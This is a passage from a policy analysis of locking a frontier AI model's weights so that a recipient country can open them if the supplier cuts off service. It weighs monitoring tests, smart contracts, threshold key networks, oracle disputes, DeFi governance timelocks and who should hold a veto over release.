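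Requiring 30 failures in a row makes this kind of fault negligible again. It protects much less against a war, a sanctions order or damage to several undersea cables, any of which could stop the monitors from sending proofs for months. If there is a 2% chance of a crisis that stops the proofs for over 30 days while service continues, the chance of a false release is at least 2%, however reliable the daily tests are. Testing every hour would not reduce that 2%, but using monitors from several countries and sending proofs by satellite as well as cable would.

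A cut cable may also stop the service, in which case the monitors would correctly report a failure even though the supplier had done nothing wrong. A recipient that wants insurance against losing AI for any reason will want the file to open, but a supplier that accepted release only as a penalty for bad faith will not. The two should settle this before they choose any numbers.

The holders could instead release the key only after receiving signed reports that service has failed. The file would then stay locked if a crisis silenced the monitors, but the supplier could also keep it locked by silencing them.

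Requiring a long unbroken run of failed tests can hurt the recipient too. Suppose service has really ended, but 5% of the daily tests wrongly pass because some old part of the system still responds. The chance that the first 30 tests all fail is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Every wrong pass restarts the count, so the average wait for 30 consecutive failures is about 73 days. A supplier could also restart the count deliberately by restoring service for one day a month.

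The holders can avoid this weakness of the simple deadline in step 3 by counting failures within a window. If 27 failures in any 30 days are enough to trigger release, the chance of release by day 30 rises to about 94%, and one day of service a month no longer blocks it.

### Slower, weaker or filtered service

A supplier could avoid triggering the switch by degrading the service instead of stopping it. It could limit requests, answer slowly, refuse more questions or route them to a cheaper model. Such changes can also have ordinary explanations. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, went to the older Opus 4.8 instead, according to RANE (2026). A test that checked only whether Fable 5 responded would have missed this change.

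To notice such changes, the monitors need a record of how the model performed at the joint inspection. Suppose it answered 80% of one type of question correctly. If the monitors ask 100 new questions of that type every day, chance typically moves the daily score by about four percentage points, enough to hide a fall to 78%. Over 30 days they ask 3,000 questions, and the typical error shrinks to about 0.7 points, so a two-point fall becomes fairly clear. They can record response times and refusals from the same questions.

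The monitors' test questions have to look like ordinary traffic. If the supplier can recognise them, it can give the monitors the full model and everybody else a weaker one. Mixing the questions into the daily work of ministries and replacing them often would make them harder to recognise.

Refusals are harder to judge than speed or accuracy. Anthropic said in June 2026 that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. A recipient could see a new filter on chemistry questions as a partial cut-off, while the supplier sees it as a way to prevent chemical attacks. Comparing the recipient's service with what the supplier's domestic customers get would expose a filter aimed at the recipient alone. The comparison would not help if the supplier reduced the service for everybody, as Anthropic did on 12 June.

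A simpler standard is the locked model itself. A day counts as a failure if the best service on offer performs worse than the locked model did at the inspection, so the recipient would get the file only when it would be an improvement. Losing the newest model would not trigger a release if the remaining ones were at least as good as the locked one, which becomes more likely as the file ages.

### Faking a cut-off or a heartbeat

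If the supplier and the recipient sign the proofs themselves instead of relying on monitors, one of them can cheat. A supplier who signs alone can end service and keep signing. If only the recipient signs, it can refuse to sign while service continues and collect the weights 30 days later. Requiring both signatures still lets the recipient force a release, and accepting either one still lets the supplier prevent it.

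When the recipient reports that service has stopped and the supplier reports that it hasn't, the key holders need evidence from somebody else. They receive the same messages whichever of the two is lying, and changing the messages that the supplier and recipient exchange wouldn't fix this.

Press reports are a poor substitute for testing. During the June shutdown, a small website, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), wrongly reported that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June, and later corrected itself. Holders who relied on the first report would have restarted their count six days into the shutdown.

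Monitors inside the recipient's country can test the service directly, but the recipient controls the networks there. It could block the supplier's addresses at the border and then complain of a cut-off. One remedy is for the recipient to give the holders a thousand harmless requests after a complaint. The holders would pass these to the supplier over their own connections and return the answers. All nine institutions would then see whether the supplier was still willing to serve the recipient. The monitors would still have to measure the volume of ordinary service, because this test would not prove that the supplier could serve a whole country.

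The recipient might also provoke a real cut-off by breaking the terms of use so openly that the supplier has to respond. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* (2013) said that Edward Snowden's reported switch made him a target for people who wanted the documents published. Similarly, a group that wanted an AI model made public could attack the supplier's servers or cables and wait for the holders to act. The lock on the recipient's private key removes much of the incentive for such an attack.

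## Releasing the key when an event is reported

In principle, a smart contract (a program stored on a public blockchain) could release the key when it receives a report of the triggering event, and no single government could switch the contract off. But the contract cannot keep the key secret before then.

### Why a smart contract cannot hold the key

The many independent computers that maintain a blockchain each run the contract and compare results, so each needs all of the contract's data. If that data included the key, anyone could read it immediately. Encrypting the key wouldn't help, because the contract would need a second key to decrypt it, and that key would also be public. The contract can record that a condition has been met, but something else has to hold the key.

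Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues, in *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?*, propose a small committee whose members keep changing. They stay anonymous until they have passed their shares to the next committee and erased their own, so an attacker doesn't know whom to bribe. A separate group of nominators picks the members, each choosing one at random. A corrupt nominator can choose an accomplice, however. If a fraction *f* of all participants is corrupt, the corrupt fraction of the committee is on average

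*f* + (1 − *f*)*f* = 1 − (1 − *f*)².

When *f* is 25%, about 44% of the committee is corrupt, and when *f* is 30%, 51% is. Corrupt members must make up less than half of the committee, so *f* must stay below 1 − √0.5, or about 29%. On many blockchains, participants count in proportion to the coins they hold, so a rich state could raise *f* by buying coins.

### Threshold networks that watch a contract

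Shutter, a threshold network in use since 2022, has named operators instead. Dziembowski, Faust and Luhn, in *Shutter Network*, describe how these "keypers" share a master secret and use the same kind of encryption as quicknet. The supplier locks its key to a label of its own instead of a round number, and the keypers produce the matching decryption key when the label's condition is met. Shutter Network's *Shutter API Documentation for dApp Developers* (2024) explains how a contract could supply that condition. In the running example:

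1. The supplier publishes a contract that accepts a report of refusal only if enough of the agreed reporters have signed it.
2. It registers a label with Shutter, names an accepted report as the trigger, and sets an expiry date after which the keypers will ignore any report.
3. It encrypts the file's key with the recipient's public key and locks the result to the label.
4. If the reporters sign, the contract records the event, and the keypers see the record and publish the decryption key.

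The mathematics does not tie the key's release to the recorded event, so a majority of the keypers could produce the decryption key without any report, or refuse to produce it after a valid one. In December 2025 Brainbot, which develops the software, counted nine active keypers in the relevant group, any five of whom could produce the key. The software version it released that month added event triggers. The documentation tells users not to entrust anything of high value to the service until it is more mature and decentralised.

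Shutter may also be poorly suited to keeping a secret for 757 days. According to Dziembowski and colleagues, the simplest way to add or remove keypers is to create a new master secret, perhaps once a month. Users then encrypt new messages to a new public key, but a file encrypted to the old key would open only if the former keypers had kept their shares. During a trial in 2021, nodes twice ran out of money for transaction fees. Shutter relies on pairings, so the doubts about quicknet's cryptography apply to it too.

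Li, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Send Message to the Future?*, identify another way to sabotage a release. Some designs publish a hash of each key share so that anyone can check the share when its holder reveals it. A dishonest supplier could publish random hashes, which would make the honest holders' shares look false. Their scheme lets everyone verify the recovered secret even if the person who locked it was dishonest. In an access guarantee, the joint inspection could also prevent this, because both sides would watch the machine produce the hashes.

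### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a part of a processor meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program it is running, so the two governments could check that the program releases the key only after a valid report.

In 2026 the company Lit Protocol moved from a threshold network, Naga, to a service that handles each request inside one enclave, because coordinating several machines made every operation slower and more expensive. Seven operators had generated Naga's keys on 17 December 2025, according to Lit Protocol's *Now Live*, and the company announced the replacement within months. It planned to close Naga 30 days after the replacement went into production. *Lit V3 Is Live* announces that the new service is open to everyone, can decrypt when a contract meets a set condition, and costs a cent per second of computing.

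Speed and price hardly matter for a key that someone will use once. The supplier should worry more about physical access, since researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves on machines they controlled. The recipient should worry about software updates, because whoever controls their approval could install a program that never releases the key or releases it immediately. In Lit's case, a group of authorised signers approves new versions.

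### Witness encryption

Witness encryption would let proof of the event serve as the key. Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters proposed it in 2013. The sender encrypts a message to a statement whose proof is easy to check, and anyone with a proof can decrypt the message. For example, anyone who had solved a sudoku could decrypt a message encrypted to its grid. The supplier could encrypt the file's key to the statement that five of nine named judges have signed a finding of refusal. Anyone with those five signatures could then decrypt the key and open the file, and nobody would have to hold the key or a share of it beforehand.

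The original definition guarantees secrecy only if no proof exists, which is too weak here. A digital signature is a number, so a valid one exists before any judge has calculated it, as the solution to a sudoku exists before anyone finds it. The supplier needs the stronger guarantee that nobody can decrypt without having a proof, and cryptographers have reasons to doubt that this is achievable for every kind of statement.

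Witness encryption for arbitrary statements is still far from practical use, and none of the services above uses it. Benhamouda and colleagues called it a "cryptographic sledgehammer" in 2020 and set it aside because they wanted a design that people could plausibly run.

A narrow version already works, because a quicknet lock opens with a signature on a round number. If the nine judges shared a group secret *s*, the supplier could lock the key to the sentence "Service was refused under this agreement" instead of a round number. The judges' joint signature on that sentence, *s* times its hash, would be the decryption key. This would remove the keypers, so both sides would have to trust one group instead of two. But five judges could secretly sign the sentence and open the file, whereas a false report to Shutter would at least appear on a public record.

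### How oracles collect reports

Whichever lock the supplier uses, someone has to report what happened outside the blockchain. Chainlink, the best-known oracle network, was built mainly for numbers such as prices. Suppose ten of its operators watch a price and at most three are faulty. The network waits for seven signed observations and takes the median. Even if three of the seven are false, the median stays within the range of the honest ones. The contract accepts the report only after checking that at least four operators signed it.

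This method could report how many days out of the last 30 the service failed its tests. It is less useful when everyone agrees on the facts but disagrees about how to classify them.

UMA, another oracle network, takes questions in ordinary language. It is called an optimistic oracle because it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a betting site where users trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* gives the usual figures for the process:

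1. Somebody asserts an answer and puts up a bond, commonly about $750.
2. Anyone can challenge the answer within two hours by putting up a bond too.
3. If nobody does, the answer stands.
4. If the dispute goes to a vote, holders of the UMA token decide it over about two days, with votes in proportion to their tokens.

On Polymarket, a question goes to a vote after a second challenge, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so nobody can copy a vote already cast. UMA takes tokens from voters on the losing side.

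A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. But the average contract is a poor guide to an access guarantee, where the question would come up once, during a crisis, and two governments would dispute the answer.

### Disputed outcomes in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Polymarket users had $7 million bet on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal before April. Between 24 and 25 March, the market's implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%, although the two governments had reached no agreement. A large holder of UMA tokens then cast enough "yes" votes to sway the result, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket acknowledged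 that the outcome went against its users' expectations but did not compensate them.

That summer, people bet over $237 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He appeared in an outfit that many news outlets called a suit. The market's first result was "yes", but after a challenge UMA's voters chose "no", which became final on 8 July, according to Particle News' *Polymarket confirms no ruling on Zelenskyy suit wager and faces legal threats*. The voters had already decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

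A larger dispute in June 2026 concerned a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran. Under Polymarket's rules, an agreement counted only if it stated that hostilities had ended or would "permanently cease", or otherwise signalled a lasting end to them. In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum that promised an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but left them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. On 17 June, Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them", as quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). By then more than 99% of the voting power had backed "yes", which became the final result.

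CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports $177 million in trading on the 15 June deadline and $479 million across all the deadlines. Omer Agniyahu, a trader who lost about $2,300, calculated that the largest voter had 16.7% of the voting power and the top seven had 50.3%. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine holders controlled half of the voting power.

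The 99% majority is weaker evidence than it looks. Voters in the minority lose tokens, so someone who thinks the answer is "no" has a reason to vote "yes" if the largest holders seem likely to. In about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter also stood to gain or lose money from the ruling, according to The Defiant's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026. In most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast over half the votes.

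A fourth case was a dispute about timing. Traders had bet more than $60 million on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. It sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Polymarket advised voters that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the market settled as "no". Two traders sued on 3 July, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). A court can still award them money, but it could not reverse the wrongful release of a model's weights.

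### A sample release clause

Suppose the agreement says the key is due if the supplier has "refused service for 30 days without lawful cause". An oracle could settle only part of this condition.

| Words | What evidence can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "refused" | No answers came back | Whether someone chose to withhold them |
| "service" | Which accounts and models worked | Whether a weaker or filtered model counts |
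| "for 30 days" | The dates of the failed tests | Whether proof may arrive after a deadline |
| "lawful" | A government issued an order | Whose law applies, and whether the order was valid |
| "cause" | The reason the supplier gave | Whether that was the real reason |

The word "lawful" could defeat the guarantee. When the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable 5 in June 2026, the company could have cited that order as a lawful cause. A supplier's government can always create such a cause by passing a law, and the recipient wanted the guarantee largely because it feared that government. If the clause refers to international law instead, the reporter has to decide a question that legal experts may dispute for years.

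The cause of a suspension is hard to judge even without a hostile government. For example, a reporter ruling on Microsoft's suspension of service to Nayara Energy would have had to decide whether caution about another country's sanctions was a lawful cause, an unlawful one, or a pretext.

A clause that machines could check might read: "On at least 27 of the last 30 days, fewer than 90% of the listed accounts received answers as good as the locked model's." A network like Chainlink could report whether this had happened if its operators had access to the accounts. But the clause would also open the file if an earthquake interrupted service, or if the supplier cut the recipient off for helping terrorists. The supplier will want exceptions for such cases, and most exceptions need someone to judge whether they apply.

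### What it would cost to corrupt the reporter

The reporter could be a token vote like UMA's, a panel of arbitrators, or an international body named in the agreement. Suppose the recipient would gain $10 billion from a false release, or the supplier would lose as much from a proper one. A state that had closed its own AI programme might well value a frontier model that highly.

UMA tokens cost about 51 cents each in 2026. If holders of 30 million tokens vote honestly and a simple majority decides, an attacker needs slightly more than 30 million tokens, which would cost about $15 million. If buying that many tripled the average price, the attacker would spend about $46 million. Bribing a few large holders might be cheaper.

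With three arbitrators, an attacker has to win over two. Suppose each arbitrator would lose $20 million in income and penalties if caught, and expects a 50% chance of being caught. A purely selfish arbitrator would then accept anything above $10 million, so two would cost about $20 million. Most arbitrators are not purely selfish, and if they demanded ten times as much, the total would be $200 million. Some would refuse any sum. If each arbitrator has a 50% chance of reporting the offer, the attacker has a 25% chance of approaching two without being exposed.

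The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has 35 member states. If a similar board decided by simple majority, the attacker would need 18 votes. At $100 million in aid or trade concessions per vote, the attacker would pay $1.8 billion.

| Reporter | Needed for a false ruling | Assumed cost | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vote | Just over 30 million tokens | $15 million to $46 million | Under 0.5% |
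| Panel of three | Two arbitrators | $20 million to $200 million | 0.2% to 2% |
| Board of 35 states | 18 states | $1.8 billion | 18% |

Corrupting any of the three would cost less than the model is worth, though the true figures could be several times higher or lower. The board looks the hardest to bribe, but a powerful supplier may already influence many of its members through trade and military aid. The board might also depend on a report by a few inspectors, who would cost no more to bribe than arbitrators, or it might fail to reach a decision.

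An attacker can also corrupt the evidence instead of the judges. In 2023 the High Court in London found that a company had used fraud, including bribes to a Nigerian official, to win an arbitration award against Nigeria. The award had grown to about $11 billion with interest. The court did not find that the arbitrators were corrupt.

A token vote seems unsuitable for deciding whether to release a frontier model's key, because the voters are often anonymous, need not give reasons, and may have bets on the result. Yellow reports that Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency firms, has argued that Polymarket should make such rulings itself. In an access guarantee, the equivalent would be letting the supplier judge its own conduct. A panel of named people who publish their reasons looks better, especially if a separate international body measures the service and the panel decides only the questions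 that the measurements don't settle.

### Whether the human choice has come back

A panel brings back some of the discretion that automatic release was meant to remove. Its members are supposed to decide whether the supplier refused service, not whether releasing the model is wise. But arbitrators who fear the model could rule that the refusal had a lawful cause, and outsiders could not easily tell whether fear had influenced them. A vague clause makes such a ruling easier to justify.

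In the earlier example, the chance of release had to be above 60% for the state to choose access over its own programme. Suppose the lock works 95% of the time. If a narrow clause leads the panel to rule correctly in 90% of cut-offs, the chance of release is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. If a vague clause lowers the panel's accuracy to 50%, the chance is under 48%, and the state should keep its programme. So a guarantee that depends on a panel can be credible, but only if the panel's question is narrow and the supplier doesn't control who sits on it. The agreement should name the members and their replacements at the start, because a supplier that can veto appointments could leave the panel without a quorum by 2028.

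The supplier can limit the panel's power further by also time-locking the key to open on 1 January 2029. The panel could then release the key earlier but could not prevent its release. If the supplier cut off access in March 2027 and the panel was bribed or deadlocked, the recipient would lose 21 months of access instead of losing the model permanently. However, the key would be more likely to be opened early, since an attacker would need to break only one of the two locks, and the supplier would have to give up the weights in 2029 even if it had never refused service.

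## Leaving time to cancel a release

A compulsory wait before the key comes out would give somebody a chance to stop a mistaken or dangerous release. Programmers call such a wait a timelock. A governance timelock keeps an approved action waiting in public for a set period, during which someone can usually cancel it. It is easy to confuse with time-lock encryption, which hides a key until a set date and which nobody can cancel.

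Most experience with governance timelocks comes from decentralised finance, where smart contracts lend and exchange digital money and holders of a tradable token vote on changes to the contracts.

### How the wait works

Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, takes every change through the same steps:

1. Someone with at least 25,000 votes proposes the exact instructions to run, and others have two days to review them.
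2. Holders of Compound's COMP token vote for three days. The proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour.
3. Anyone can then queue the proposal, which starts a two-day wait.
4. After the wait, anyone can execute it.

A change therefore takes at least a week. The proposer can cancel it at any time before execution, and so can anyone else if the proposer's votes fall below the threshold. A separate Pause Guardian can switch off borrowing and three other functions in an emergency, but cannot switch them back on or stop customers from withdrawing their money.

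OpenZeppelin, which publishes standard contracts for other projects to reuse, assigns proposing, cancelling and executing to separate roles, although proposers can also cancel by default. An operation is "waiting" until its timer runs out and "ready" after that. Proposers who want to shorten the minimum delay have to schedule the change and wait out the existing delay first.

OpenZeppelin explains that the delay lets users who object to a change either leave or persuade a canceller to stop it. Only the second option would help with a locked file, because nobody can opt out of the effects of a released AI model the way a depositor can leave a lending service by withdrawing money.

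*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026), a review of how decentralized autonomous organizations govern themselves, points out that a timelock alone does not prevent an unsafe action. Someone has to notice the problem in time, and someone must have the power to cancel the action.

### How people have used the wait

Compound's Proposal 62, which changed how the service rewarded its customers, took effect on 29 September 2021. It contained a coding error that let some customers claim far too much COMP, but it had passed by 729,781 votes to none, and nobody had stopped it in a full week. Within hours, a member proposed switching off the rewards, but the safeguard against rushed changes also applied to repairs, so any fix would take at least seven days, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021).

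That first repair won its vote, but its author used the waiting period to cancel it because it would have broken other companies' software. The reviewers of Proposal 62 had not used theirs to catch its error. A better repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the error. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that customers had returned about 163,000 COMP by the middle of the month and still held about 200,000, worth roughly $60 million. The key to a locked file should also be released only after a long delay, with a quick way to cancel the release.

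Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency, had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority bypass the normal one and put a change into effect 24 hours after it was proposed, as Halborn explains. In April 2022 an attacker submitted one proposal to send themselves Beanstalk's funds and another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. A day later the attacker took out more than $1 billion in flash loans, which must be repaid within the same transaction, according to Immunefi's *Hack Analysis*. The attacker used the loans to buy enough votes to pass the proposals and execute them immediately, taking about $181 million and keeping about $76 million of it.

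The 24 hours came before the vote. People could read the proposals during that time but could not tell they would pass, and once they had passed, nobody had time to object. A window for cancelling a key release therefore has to come after the final decision, including any decision made by an emergency procedure. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that Beanstalk later put a group of human signatories in control.

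Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where digital money came from, lost control of its voting system on 20 May 2023. An attacker had copied an earlier, accepted proposal and added a function that could destroy the proposal's program. Reviewers missed the function. After the vote, the attacker used it to destroy the program and put a different one in its place, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of such attacks. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) reports that the new program gave the attacker enough fake votes to take over.

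More time might not have helped, because voters had approved a location on the blockchain whose contents could change. The institutions holding shares of a model's key could face a similar trick, such as a software update presented as routine that sends out their shares. They should compare the hash of any program they run with the one both governments approved.

In July 2024 a group of investors used Proposal 289 to try for the third time to move about $24 million in COMP from Compound's treasury into their own investment scheme. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) count more than 680,000 COMP held by the group, about twice what other members suspected. The group cast 82% of the votes in favour in the last 34 minutes of voting, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

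Everyone then knew what was about to happen and had two days to act. But Compound had no independent party who could veto the proposal, so its other members had to negotiate with the investors they wanted to stop. The wait gave members time to prevent the transfer, but it also let the investors withdraw the proposal in exchange for a plan to share some of Compound's income with COMP holders.

The most recent of these cases, in August 2026, involved Term Finance, another lending service. It let changes to its pooled deposits go ahead unless depositors voted to veto them. An attacker deposited half an ether, Ethereum's currency, and submitted a proposal with the same wording as routine ones. It was public for six days, and nobody vetoed it. Its first instruction cut a second, seven-day delay to zero, and the rest sent the deposits to the attacker in the same transaction, according to Sawinyh's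 reconstruction from blockchain records in *Term Finance* (2026). The attacker raided the pools again 22 minutes later and took about $8.5 million in total, roughly two thirds of the money in them, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026).

Analysts disagree about whether the attacker needed a majority of the votes. Sawinyh thinks the attacker didn't, because the deposit bought only 0.017% of the main pool. Anmol (2026), in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, writes that this was still a majority of the votes, because almost nobody else had activated theirs. Anmol's account fits better with what happened next. According to Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, the largest depositor activated its votes more than an hour too late, but other depositors saved two further pools by activating theirs.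 On either account, a proposal could switch off the delay meant to restrain it, whereas under OpenZeppelin's rule that change would also have had to wait.

These cases probably understate how well people use a cancellation window, since thefts attract more attention than quiet cancellations. Pahari and colleagues mention nine proposals that Aave, another lending service, cancelled after they had passed. They also examined ten attempts to take over a project by buying its tokens. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. In one of the five that succeeded, someone had the power to veto but did nothing. This small sample is modest evidence that vetoes help.

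Two governments would presumably watch the release of a frontier model more closely than Term's depositors watched their pools. So neglect seems less of a danger for a locked file than the kind of bargaining that followed Proposal 289.

### What a supplier can still cancel

Cancellation works only while somebody is withholding a key share that the recipient needs. If the supplier hands over a key locked only to a quicknet round or a puzzle, the supplier can announce a cancellation in 2028, but the recipient will still be able to open the file.

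The mixed lock described earlier allows a veto because the recipient needs shares from five of the nine institutions as well as the quicknet signature. Five institutions can cancel the release permanently by erasing their shares, since the remaining four are too few to open the lock. If the institutions only withhold their shares, they can change their minds later.

A veto rules out some of the backups that make a release reliable. Suppose the supplier uses three locks, quicknet, the nine holders and a chain of hashes, and any two of them open the file. If the holders refuse, the other two locks still open it, though possibly years late. To give the holders a veto, the supplier has to require their lock plus either of the other two. If each lock has an independent 5% chance of never opening, as in the earlier example, this raises the chance of a failed release from 0.7% to 5.2%, even if nobody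 uses the veto.

For the release on 1 January 2029, the window could work like this:

1. On 2 December 2028, the nine holders announce that the release is due in 30 days.
2. Whoever has the right to cancel can send them a signed cancellation during that time.
3. If no valid cancellation arrives, they send their shares to the recipient on 1 January.

A release has to go ahead unless someone cancels it, so the party that wants to stop it has to stay alert. This default helped the thief at Term Finance, but the opposite default would let the supplier block a release by doing nothing, as xAI did with Grok 3.

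If the trigger is a loss of service, waiting another 30 days would be hard on the recipient. In the earlier example, service ended on 1 March 2027 and the holders were due to send their shares on 31 March. The extra wait would postpone this to 30 April, leaving the country without the model for two months. The cancellation window could instead run during the 23 days the two governments already have to fix the problem.

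### Who should hold the veto

| Who can cancel | Danger the veto guards against | Fear it brings back |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier alone | Any danger the supplier sees, including a hostile recipient | A supplier that wants to cut the recipient off can cancel the release too |
| The recipient alone | A model that the recipient finds dangerous or cannot protect from thieves | Any powerful state could press the recipient to cancel |
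| Both together | A danger that both governments recognise | The supplier could press the recipient to agree |
| A supermajority of third parties | A danger that one of the two governments ignores | The supplier could win over the third parties, or they could decide on policy grounds |

If the supplier alone can veto a release, the guarantee is little more than a promise. The supplier would have to refuse openly and by a deadline, which may embarrass it, but a state that is closing its AI programme should give little weight to that advantage.

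A veto held only by the recipient does the supplier no harm and could be useful. For example, a government that fears a coup may not want the weights to arrive while it is losing control of its data centres. But a neighbouring state could also pressure the government into cancelling, even if the supplier wanted the release to go ahead.

Letting third parties veto a release covers the hardest case, in which the recipient wants to misuse the model. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, has a similar arrangement. ENS (2026) describes an eight-member Security Council, five of whom can cancel an approved proposal during a two-day wait. The council cannot make or rewrite proposals or move funds. It may cancel a proposal only on listed grounds, such as a vote won through bribery, and unpopularity is not one of them.

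The council took this form after a dispute that shows how such a veto can go wrong. In June 2026, ENS members were arguing over a plan to move the project's treasury to a foundation. A member of the previous council said the plan would be a "governance attack" if it passed mainly on votes from people aligned with the project's development company, and that he would prepare a veto. Nick Johnson, a co-founder who supported the plan and controlled about half of the delegated votes, then voted down the council's renewal, according to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*. He said he supported renewal, but not with the current members. In July, voters approved a replacement with a higher threshold and a stricter mandate, and Johnson is one of its eight members.

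Both sides had a case. A council meant to stop theft was being drawn into a policy dispute, and a man whose plans it might have vetoed helped decide whether it survived. In an access guarantee, third parties might similarly use a veto meant for dangerous capabilities to block a release they merely disliked, and the supplier might arrange for friendly states to fill vacancies among them.

A higher threshold protects against both. Suppose each of nine institutions has an independent 30% chance of giving in to pressure from the supplier. There is about a 10% chance that at least five give in, but only a 0.4% chance that at least seven do. However, if the model is dangerous and each institution has a 90% chance of recognising this, requiring seven votes instead of five raises the chance of failing to cancel from 0.1% to about 5%.

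Five of the nine institutions can already block the release by withholding their shares, whatever the agreement says. To make seven refusals necessary to block it, the supplier has to let any three shares open the file, but then three corrupt institutions could be enough to open it early. The quicknet part of the mixed lock helps prevent this, because they would still need to wait for the signature or break quicknet.

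### Cancellation by consent

Of the four arrangements, requiring both governments to sign a cancellation reduces the guarantee's credibility the least. The recipient cannot lose the model without its own signature, and a hostile neighbour that obtained that signature would still need the supplier's. Joint cancellation also covers the earlier case of a model that both governments come to see as too dangerous to release.

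A clause that requires the recipient's consent to cancel a release protects the recipient only if it is free to refuse. Suppose the supplier announces in January 2028 that it will end service on 1 February unless the recipient signs a cancellation. If the date is the only trigger, a recipient that refuses has no service for 11 months and then gets an ageing model. Many governments would sign. If a cut-off also triggers a release, the threat is much weaker, because ending service would open the file within weeks. A consent clause is therefore safer in an agreement that has both triggers, although the supplier could still threaten to withhold trade, loans or military protection.

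Without a consent clause, such threats would gain the supplier less. The supplier could demand that the recipient delete the locked file, but nobody could prove that the recipient hadn't kept a hidden copy. Bribing or threatening voters is less worthwhile for the same reason when they cannot prove how they voted. A clause that lets the recipient order the nine institutions to erase their shares gives the supplier something more reliable to demand.

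Several rules would make forced consent harder to obtain:

- The recipient's first signature only suspends the release. The cancellation becomes permanent if the recipient confirms it 90 days later, so the supplier has to keep up the pressure for three months.
- The government and the legislature both have to sign. As with the bet of Schelling's house buyer, a commitment is harder to undo when more people have to agree.
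- The institutions erase their shares only after the supplier has delivered a replacement model of similar ability and both sides have inspected it.

The replacement rule looks the most useful. A supplier honestly worried about one dangerous model can usually offer a safer one, and a supplier that refuses to offer anything gives the recipient good reason to doubt its motives. The 90-day rule still lets the governments react quickly to a real danger, because the suspension takes effect immediately. However, a recipient that depends heavily enough on the supplier may confirm whatever the supplier wants, and no wording will prevent that.

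The recipient can also exploit the clause. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the supplier needs the recipient's signature and may have to pay or make concessions to get it, as Compound's members had to make concessions to the investors behind Proposal 289. A recipient that doesn't share the supplier's fear could refuse any offer. Requiring consent is adequate when the worst outcome of a release is commercial loss or embarrassment. If the model might help someone kill large numbers of people, the supplier also needs a third party that can veto the release for that reason alone, or it should lock up a less capable model.

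### Vetoes that expire, need reasons or only postpone

The parties can make a veto less threatening by limiting it, for example with an expiry date. When ENS created its first council in 2024, it limited the veto to two years, which it said would give members time to strengthen their defences against takeovers. After that, anyone could switch the veto off.

An expiry date does little to limit a veto if renewal becomes routine. Compound appointed a guardian with a veto after the dispute over Proposal 289. Tally, a site where token-holders vote, lists a proposal to extend the role by six months, to September 2025, followed by one to extend it by another 12 months. In February 2026, seven months before the role was due to lapse, members extended it to February 2030 with Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026). The extensions may well have been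 sensible, since attacks continued elsewhere. But a recipient that accepted a six-month veto in 2026 would not want it still in force in 2030.

For a locked file, the supplier can make the expiry date much harder to move. It gives the nine institutions their shares for release on 1 January 2029, and also locks a separate copy of the whole key to a quicknet round on 1 July 2029. If the institutions cancel in December, the file still opens on 1 July, and no vote can extend the delay. But nobody can stop the release permanently, and anyone who breaks quicknet can open the file early without the institutions. Given the doubts about quicknet's mathematics in late 2026, the supplier should not do this with a dangerous model.

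Another way to limit cancellations is to require reasons for them. When the ENS council cancels a change to core contracts because somebody bought the vote, it has to publish documentary evidence. A supplier that claims a model can design pathogens could not safely publish its evidence, because the details might teach others how to design them. It could instead show the evidence to a small group of experts whom both governments had approved in advance. Giving reasons restrains a supplier only if somebody can reject them, so the agreement should say that the release goes ahead unless those experts accept the evidence within a set time.

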